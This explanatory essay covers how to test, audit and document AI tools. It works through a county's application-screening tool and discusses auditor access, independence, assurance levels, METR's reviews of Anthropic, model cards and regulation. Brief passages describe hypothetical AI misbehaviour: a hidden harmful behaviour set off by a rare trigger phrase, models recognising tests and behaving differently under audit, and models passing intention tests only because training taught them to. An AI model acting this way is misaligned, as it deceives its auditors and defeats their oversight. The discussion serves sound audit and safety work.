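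A seller who promises faster work should also give the error rate from the same test. Public bodies can also overlook this. Ho and colleagues describe a performance plan in which the US Social Security Administration repeatedly emphasises automation and aims to cut the processing time for initial disability claims to 215 days. The plan includes measures of overpayment and underpayment across whole programmes, but very little about how the agency will measure the accuracy of the automated steps.

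### The right to test

A contract can forbid the kind of test described here. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to license a generative AI product from a fast-growing start-up. The school had experts on AI governance and a standing AI committee, yet the licence prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The company dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Perhaps the school had more bargaining power than it had realised, or perhaps the clause was standard text that the company cared little about. Such clauses are worth looking for and may be easy to remove, though one case can't show how common they are.

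US federal agencies have firmer rules, set out in two memos that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. According to Ho and colleagues, one memo requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deploying it, assess its likely effects, and have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps in that assessment. The other, on purchasing, requires agencies to make sure their contracts allow the required testing. It also calls for plans that define measurable outcomes and actively involve staff in monitoring them.

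The memos are easier to change than a statute, and the 2025 memos replaced two from 2024. They do not bind counties, schools or private companies, but a county can copy their terms into its own contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector.

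The county's contract should allow it to:

- test the tool on its own files before the final payment and after every update;
- use outside testers;
- keep the tool's outputs as evidence;
- share the results with other public bodies;
- leave without penalty if the tool fails the agreed acceptance rule.

A vendor may reasonably ask for conditions on a test, such as a limit on the number of test files, a ban on using the test to copy the model, or a week to point out mistakes before the county publishes anything. Letting the vendor veto publication would go too far, because other buyers would then hear only about the tests that went well.

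### When to call a specialist

Small tests cannot measure rare errors. If the tool got all 120 files right, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%, which would mean about 250 errors in the county's 10,000 applications a year. That may be acceptable if an error only delays a letter. If an error could cut off someone's aid, the county needs a much larger test, and a statistician should plan it.

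The risk of serious harm is a reason to bring in a specialist, even when errors seem common enough for staff to count themselves. Data Foundation's *Tested but Not Evaluated* describes a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. Over two years it wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and its error rate may have reached 93%. Families lost their homes, pay and tax refunds. A specialist could have designed a proper trial and looked for groups at particular risk, but a caseworker could have discovered that something was badly wrong without one. If 93% of the accusations were false, a caseworker who investigated ten of them, chosen at random, would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least seven false ones. An office should do a small check like this without waiting for a full trial.

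Specialists are also necessary when staff can't tell whether an output is right. For example, an office may have nobody who can read the Vietnamese version of a letter, and a clerk can't judge a summary of an applicant's medical records. Fluent writing makes it even harder to tell. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

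People with some relevant knowledge can still miss an AI system's errors. In a 2024 study by Samia Kabir and colleagues, people with programming experience compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human-written answers, and overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. Current models make fewer errors than the ChatGPT in that study, but rarer errors may be even harder to notice.

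Visible clues are also becoming less useful. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Recognising an AI image and finding an error are different skills, but both become harder when the output looks polished.

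Users' impressions can be too harsh as well as too generous. Ho and colleagues describe a NIST pilot in which users tried seven AI applications and expert annotators later reviewed what happened. Users rated one application's risk of invalid output at 5.0 out of 10, while the annotators rated it at 3.6. For another, users rated the risk at 2.2 and the annotators at 3.5.

For the Vietnamese letters, the county could hire two translators with no connection to the vendor. Each would translate a random sample back into English without seeing the original, and a clerk could check whether the letter still asked for the right document. A wrong request might be the back-translator's mistake, so the other translator should look at those letters before the county counts them as failures. The clerk couldn't judge whether the Vietnamese was polite or easy to follow, so the translators would have to score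 that.

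## Independent audit: access, independence and competence

An independent audit is an assessment by a party that neither built nor sells the system and has no stake in the result. The county would hire translators because nobody in its office reads Vietnamese, but it might hire an auditor even if its own staff could do the testing. The vendor wants the sale, and the official who picked the tool may want the choice to look wise, so neither has much reason to search hard for faults.

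An outsider can also find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning without running any tests. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. That part covered the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research, and some of its evidence came from a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the detail and framing of its questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. These objections do not show that the conclusion was false.

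Outside auditors vary in how independent they are. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if it doesn't. Other writers call both "third-party", so a buyer who sees that term in a brochure should ask who hired the auditor.

### The course of an audit

A favourable audit report can be misleading if the audit's scope was narrow. An audit of the county's online applications alone, for example, would have missed the tool's trouble with handwriting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in how the rules for such work develop.

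*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most capable models, argues that auditors should be able to define their own measures, not just check those the company prefers. Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong. The table applies this to the county's threshold of 90% sensitivity, using 95% confidence intervals.

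| Incomplete files caught, of 300 | Auditor presumes that the tool meets the threshold | Auditor presumes that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 259 or fewer | Fails | Fails |
| 260 to 280 | Passes | Fails |
| 281 or more | Passes | Passes |

If a tool catches 270 files, exactly 90%, whether it passes depends only on what the auditor presumes. The presumption also affects how much the vendor will cooperate, because a vendor whose tool is presumed good enough has no reason to hand over evidence that might show otherwise. If the tool is presumed not to be good enough, the vendor has to supply enough evidence to convince the auditor. The county's acceptance rule already puts this burden on the vendor, which is reasonable for a purchase. A regulator seeking to fine the vendor would usually have to carry the burden itself.

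After agreeing on access, the auditor tests the system and may also examine how people built and use it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call this wider examination "assurance" and keep "audit" for a check of results, usually after deployment. In their procedure, an assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, then rates each stage of the work against a table of good practice. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems particular to each. Two trials by the procedure's own designers are only early evidence that it works. But interviews can reveal problems that test files cannot, such as the county's clerks not having been told what to do when they disagree with a flag.

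The developer should then see the draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Suppose the tool missed 18 of 300 incomplete files, and the developer shows that six of the 18 were complete after all. The auditor should reclassify those six, which raises the tool's sensitivity from 94% to 95.9%, and should also recheck some of the 282 files the tool appeared to flag correctly. If the developer asks the auditor to drop the results for handwritten files because the tool did badly on them, the auditor should refuse.

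The auditor's opinion should be no broader than the evidence. A useful opinion would be "Version 3.2 met both thresholds on this county's applications from March to June, but not on handwritten ones", rather than "the tool is accurate". Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard report that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full text.

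Finally, the opinion should state when it expires. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's management, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The county's audit might lapse when the vendor replaces version 3.2 or the county redesigns its form.

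### Laboratories, certifiers and auditors of claims

A vendor's claim that its product has "passed an independent assessment" could mean several things, because assessors examine different things and work to different standards.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | How a system performs on particular cases | ISO/IEC 17025, on the competence of laboratories |
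| Certifier of management systems | How an organisation manages its AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation; ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 for the certifier |
| Auditor of claims | Whether the evidence supports a stated claim | ISO/IEC 17029, on validation and verification bodies; for accountants, assurance standards such as ISAE 3000 |

A management system certificate is the easiest of these to misread. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have procedures for identifying and handling the risks of its AI, but it sets no minimum sensitivity for any product, so a certified vendor could still sell a tool that misses half of the incomplete handwritten files. A laboratory may measure sensitivity very well, but it need not check whether its test cases resemble the county's applications; that check is the job of an auditor of claims.

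Assessors can seek accreditation, in which another body checks their competence and impartiality for a defined type of work. A laboratory accredited for electrical safety tests may still know nothing about language models. Desai describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

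### What each level of access lets an auditor test

Auditors and developers disagree most about how much of a system an auditor needs to see. Cen and Alur compare the options.

| What the auditor can examine | What this can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Groups that the data underrepresent; false statements about the data | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce very different models |
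| Training procedure | What the developer trained the system to pursue | How the finished model behaves |
| Model skeleton (the design without its trained parameters) | What goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect | Whether the system meets a given standard |
| Trained model, through queries only | How the system responds to any input the auditor chooses | What the developer intended, and whether it followed good practice |
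| Trained model, including its parameters | The same, plus clues about which parts of an input drive the output | The choices that the developer made in training |

Cen and Alur give examples of what auditors can learn from the partial views. Facebook's training objective gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. An auditor who saw the objective could have asked the company to justify it. When X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts it showed users came from accounts they followed. An auditor could not have determined from either view exactly which posts a particular user would see.

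In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the system. As Cen and Alur summarise the argument, an auditor limited to queries struggles to understand the system as a whole and cannot study its components separately. Simple tests may mislead, methods for explaining a system from outside are limited, and an auditor who finds a failure may be unable to suggest a remedy.

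Cen and Alur agree that more access allows a deeper audit, but argue that queries are enough to test many important properties. They compare queries to crash-testing a car and full access to inspecting every part of it. A crash test requires less technical skill than a full inspection and no access to trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat the same test after the maker changes the design. Social scientists have used this approach on people for decades. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, tested employers without seeing their selection processes. They answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

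Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. To check whether the county's tool catches 90% of incomplete files, an auditor needs files, reference answers and permission to run the tool. Reading the model's parameters would add little. But suppose a developer claims that its model has no hidden harmful behaviour, and a phrase that appears in one request in a million triggers such behaviour. An auditor who sent random requests would need about 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the training data, the auditor might find the examples that taught the model to respond to the phrase. Cen and Alur also suggest that it may be right to cap the number of queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model, but a cap would make rare behaviour even harder to find.

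Language models that recognise a test can behave differently during an audit than in practice, and inspecting a model's internals would not necessarily reveal this. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results of query-only audits are guaranteed to match how the AI would behave in practice, unlike audits of human staff, who can change their behaviour while being audited.

Companies can also give auditors more than query access without disclosing everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the company may read. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can confirm which model the auditor tested.

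### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

In 2000, the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted which other services auditors could sell to the listed companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so the law limited the conflict of interest without removing it.

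An AI auditor whose income depends on the developer faces similar pressure. The choice of auditor can also distort results, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a poor tool has a 20% chance of passing any one audit, because auditors use different cases and methods. If the vendor can commission five unrelated audits without disclosing them and publish only the best, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public register that listed each audit at the start would also help, because readers would know about the other four audits and could ask for their results.

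The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo annual audits and sets rules on auditors' independence. According to Cen and Alur's summary, an organisation may not audit the same service for more than ten consecutive years, or sell the service's provider other services in the year before or after an audit. The second rule addresses a problem Desai also raises, which is that a firm is poorly placed to judge safeguards it helped to design. However, ten years is long enough for an auditor to become very close to a client. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

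Pooled funding would weaken the link between the auditor's fee and its verdict. Ten counties interested in the same tool could each pay a tenth of the cost and choose the auditor together. An eleventh county could then read the published report for free, which gives every county a reason to wait for others to pay. A levy on vendors would avoid this problem if an independent fund collected the money and assigned the auditors.

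Somebody also has to check the auditors' competence. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). These organisations could gain work if audits became normal or compulsory, which is a reason to look closely at the paper's case for more auditing. But its proposals on disclosure and accreditation would also constrain them.

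### Proposed levels of assurance

A favourable report could come from a two-week review of a company's documents or from a year of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels apply to the audit, not the system, so a system could fail a high-level audit.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
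|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on what the company supplies, and conclusions mainly about particular systems | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
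| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including unreliable performance), information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, because these can cause harm even if they are never sold.

Cost is one objection to independent audits. Desai points out that assurance will leave gaps across the market if smaller developers can't afford it. A fair response is to vary the depth of the audit with the possible harm, as the levels allow.

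Developers also worry about secrecy, since each auditor is another place from which information could leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March 2026, and that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near-misses. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. These precedents show that such sharing can work, but not that a small nonprofit can protect a leading model from a determined government.

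Auditors with the necessary expertise are hard to hire, partly because AI companies want to hire the same people. In autumn 2026, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills could work together, but they accept that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality.

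Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic difficulty that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its intentions only because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra considers auditing valuable but worries that discussion of it has advanced faster than the science. This objection applies much less to the county's tool, because the restated claim gives an auditor a definite threshold to check.

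### Audits of the most capable models

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

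As Desai points out, the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, might win business from stricter definitions, but the accord does lack them.

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines of December 31, 2026, for hiring an external auditor and January 31, 2027, for having minimum internal standards for their controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. The auditor's job is also unclear. It is to assess the company's controls under the accord, but to "monitor model safety" according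 to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor that did both might have to assess its own monitoring as one of the company's safeguards.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, but the requirement does not take effect until 2028. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a non-binding congressional discussion draft from June, also includes provisions on independent verification.

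Governments also test some models themselves before release. In 2024, US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked developers for a month of access before they release advanced models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Officials finished a framework for these voluntary reviews by August 1, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president in September to publish it.

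Government testers have the advantage of not being paid by developers. It is sensible for them to keep their test cases secret, as NIST does in its sequestered tests, but NIST publishes the task and the measure. If a review's criteria are also secret, outsiders cannot tell what a model had to do to satisfy the reviewers.

METR's work with Anthropic went deeper than a pre-release test, and its terms changed over a few weeks. In October, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication but did neither. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Japanese article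 by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR took no payment for its next assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Accenture, another evaluator Anthropic chose, partners with the company to sell services that use Claude. Readers of Accenture's findings should know about this partnership, though it does not make a fair evaluation impossible.

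METR published that assessment on November 5, after interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

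According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

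Readers of a company's accounts do not see the invoices either, but financial auditors follow settled standards, and the PCAOB can inspect their working papers. METR has no comparable standards, and it says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's readers therefore have to rely on its judgment as well as its honesty. An inspector with access to the unredacted evidence, such as the auditor of auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose, could check that judgment without making the evidence public.

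METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic even though Anthropic had redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

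## Documentation: what has to be written down

The county's test involves fewer secrets than METR's study of Anthropic. After testing the tool, the county can write a report that lets someone else, such as an official in a neighbouring county or whoever takes over the contract in three years, check the claim without repeating the test. Collins (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, argues that a scientific paper should give readers enough information to reach their own conclusions, and notes that the paper is "often the only tangible evidence that the study was ever done".

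### One result, two reports

Suppose the county runs the tool on 3,000 applications. It could report the result like this:

> In rigorous testing on thousands of real applications, the tool was 97% accurate and met all of the county's requirements.

Or it could report the same result like this:

> The tool is meant to flag missing documents for a clerk to check. From March to June 2026, version 3.2 processed 3,000 consecutive applications once each, on the vendor's default settings. The county left out 64 repeat applications from the same households. Two clerks who could not see the flags labelled every file as complete or incomplete, and a third settled 140 disagreements. The tool flagged 282 of 300 incomplete files (94%; 95% interval 90.7% to 96.2%) and correctly left 2,619 of 2,700 complete files unflagged (97%; 96.3% to 97.6%). It crashed on nine files, which count as errors. It met the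 thresholds the county had set in February, which were 90% for incomplete files and 95% for complete ones. It flagged only 10 of 20 incomplete handwritten files, so clerks should check all handwritten applications. The county paid for the test, and the vendor saw none of the files beforehand. The result no longer applies if the vendor changes the version or the county changes its form.

Both reports are accurate, since the tool was right on 2,901 of the 3,000 files, but only the second lets a reader calculate how the tool might perform elsewhere. An official in a county where 1% of applications are incomplete can work out that about 24% of the tool's flags there would be right. If a third of the incomplete files in another county were handwritten, the tool would catch about 81% of incomplete files there, and even a generous reading of the handwriting result would leave that figure below 90%.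 The counts also show that the tool would have failed if it had caught two fewer incomplete files.

| What to write down | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Whether their own use falls within it |
| Exact version and settings | Whether the seller is offering the system that the testers used |
| Source of the cases, how testers chose them, and dates | Whether the cases resemble their own |
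| Who set the reference answers, and how | How far wrong labels could have moved the score |
| Counts and intervals | Other measures, and how narrowly the system passed |
| Results by subgroup | What to expect from a different mix of cases |
| Exclusions and failed runs | Whether the missing cases could change the verdict |
| Known failures | Which cases a person should handle |
| Who paid and who ran the test | Which errors the testers had least reason to look for |
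| Changes that void the result | Whether the result still applies |

### Cards, test reports, checklists and safety cases

A model card is a short summary of a trained model, covering its intended use, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Cards help buyers narrow down a long list of models, but a model is only one part of most products. A system card is supposed to cover the rest. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards still focus on the model and leave out parts such as access controls, logging and usage limits. They also reveal little or nothing about the origin of the training data, so buyers cannot verify the developer's claims about it. The paper calls for "living" cards that record each update and each hazard the developer has fixed.

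*Eval Factsheets* (2025) also criticizes model cards for including performance figures without a structured way to record how testers obtained them or what they assumed. A test report, like the county's longer paragraph, provides this information. But it covers only one version of the system on one set of cases, so a reader elsewhere has to judge how well those cases match their own.

Medical journals use checklists to make researchers report how they did a study. STARD-AI, the checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist, and more than 240 people helped develop it (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Researchers have to report, for example, how they handled missing results and whether the people who set the reference answers could see the software's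 output. TRIPOD+AI is a similar checklist for prediction models and covers how researchers developed and validated them.

A reporting checklist covers whether a paper describes its methods, not whether those methods were sound. A study that used only one hospital's clearest scans could satisfy every item by disclosing that choice. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* therefore recommends adding PROBAST+AI, which reviewers use to judge a study's risk of bias.

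Researchers can also leave items blank. One team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* lists a location in the paper for 39 of the 48 entries. The nine blanks include the planned sample size, error analysis, funding and commercial interests. Some blanks may be legitimate, because certain items apply only to some studies, but a reader cannot tell which blanks those are.

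Safety cases, which the new UN rules require for driverless cars, use evidence to argue for a conclusion. The county's conclusion might be that the tool will not increase the number of applicants who wait because nobody noticed a gap in their file. That would be true only if the tool catches at least 90% of incomplete files, clerks read every handwritten application, they keep checking the files that the tool does not flag, and the county retests after each update. Writing out the argument makes it clear that the test report supports only the first of these conditions.

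A safety case can fail because its writer usually wants the conclusion to be true. It can also sound stronger than it is. If it rests on four independent supports, each with a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 81%.

### How complete the documents are

Several recent studies of model cards have found that developers write more about what a model can do than about its limits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, about 60% named uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% covered interpretability. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, found a similar emphasis on capability and reliability over fairness and explainability, though in only ten cards.

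The studies disagree about how common performance figures are. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that they made up a negligible part of the cards in another collection, and *MetaGAI* (2026) cites earlier work in which evaluation sections were often missing or incomplete. Different samples and scoring methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Even the 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a card can include a metric without giving the number of cases used to calculate it.

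The evidence on medical devices is more detailed, because the FDA publishes information about each device it authorizes. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed recalls of the same devices.

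| Clinical performance study in the public record | Devices | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 (55.9%) | 13 (2.6%) |
| Record states that there was none | 218 (24.1%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 (19.9%) | 13 (7.2%) |

Even a reported study often came with few details. Of the 505 records, 259 omitted the study's design, 183 gave the device's sensitivity, 145 had information on results by sex and 117 on results by age. A hospital could therefore look up the sensitivity of only about one in five of the 903 devices. (For some, such as software that sharpens images, sensitivity would mean little.)

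The recall rate was nearly three times as high for devices with no information as for those with a reported study, but much of that gap may have other causes. Recalls affected 12.1% of devices with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high for devices with no information. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so it includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still counted this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

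The true association could also be stronger than 1.39. The method pulls uncertain estimates toward no effect, and it adjusts for problems that users reported after the device went on sale. The adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing if poor testing causes those problems. The earlier study of 950 devices found a clearer association, but neither study can show that better documentation prevents recalls.

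Evidence of benefit to patients is much scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. They found the trials through identifiers on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any that a company did not mention there. They also note that a lack of public evidence does not prove weak oversight, because the FDA sees information that outsiders do not.

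### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before selling the system. The documentation must describe the test procedures and the main features of the test data, and include signed and dated test reports. Authorities can demand these documents, but the public has no general right to them. Buyers receive instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

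These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that certain EU product laws already cover, such as medical devices.

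A listed system already on the market by the first date is exempt from the duties unless its maker later modifies it substantially. This gives makers a reason to sell early and avoid large changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in annual turnover can use simplified documentation. The Act's separate documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

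The United States is withdrawing a requirement that, since January 2025, has made federally certified health-record software give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it supplies, such as a sepsis alert. These facts include the tool's intended use, training data, validation, performance and funding. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, called model cards, to a nutrition label.

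The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, proposed ending the requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the final rule, issued in October 2026, removes only 14 but still ends the model-card duty from December 28. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. Many of the tools fall outside the FDA's device reviews, so a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract.

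### When documents become paperwork

ONC's main argument for removing the model cards was that clinicians rarely opened them. It also said the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters replied that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. Both sides may be right about who reads the cards, since a nurse answering an alert has no time to study training data. If the commenters are right, the number of clinicians who open a card is a poor measure of its value. A better measure would be how often a card led a hospital to reject a tool or restrict its use.

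Documentation can be worse than useless if it gives false reassurance about a system that needs urgent attention, as the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft did. In 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left more than 40% of the identified hazards open, and careful work would have revealed the fire risk.

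Language models make it easier to produce documents that look complete. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is one of several recent papers on software that writes model cards. Such software can collect results that a developer has scattered over many pages, but it cannot supply results for tests that nobody ran. A card with every heading filled in is therefore becoming weaker evidence that its developer took care.

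Readers can check some of the figures by tracing them back to the records. An official could draw 60 of the county's 3,000 files at random and compare the saved scan, the tool's output and the clerks' labels with the reported result. If 5% of the results were wrong, this check would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with about 40% for a check of ten files.

### What to publish and what to hold back

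Records can be valuable even when the organisation keeping them does not publish them. In a Medicare pilot in six states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This is not an error rate if the AI was meant to pass doubtful requests to people. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, so patients had good reason to want the figures.

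Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing test results than to publishing code. The county's longer report contains nothing about how the tool works. The vendor may dislike the sentence on handwriting, but a competitor could not use it to copy the product.

The test files need more protection, because they contain applicants' private details and a vendor could train on them. The county can instead publish a description of how it selected the files, along with a few invented examples. It can also publish a hash of the sealed test set before the test, so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody replaced the difficult cases.

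Results for very small groups can identify people. If only two applicants wrote in a particular language, a table showing that the tool missed one of them may reveal whose file was incomplete. Merging that group with others protects the applicants but may hide a failure, so the county could give the full table to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

Whether to publish a known weakness depends on who could exploit it. A bank that revealed which forged pay slips its fraud detector missed would help forgers. The county takes little risk by announcing that its tool misreads handwriting, because applicants gain nothing from leaving out a document. Those who write by hand would also know to check their papers twice.
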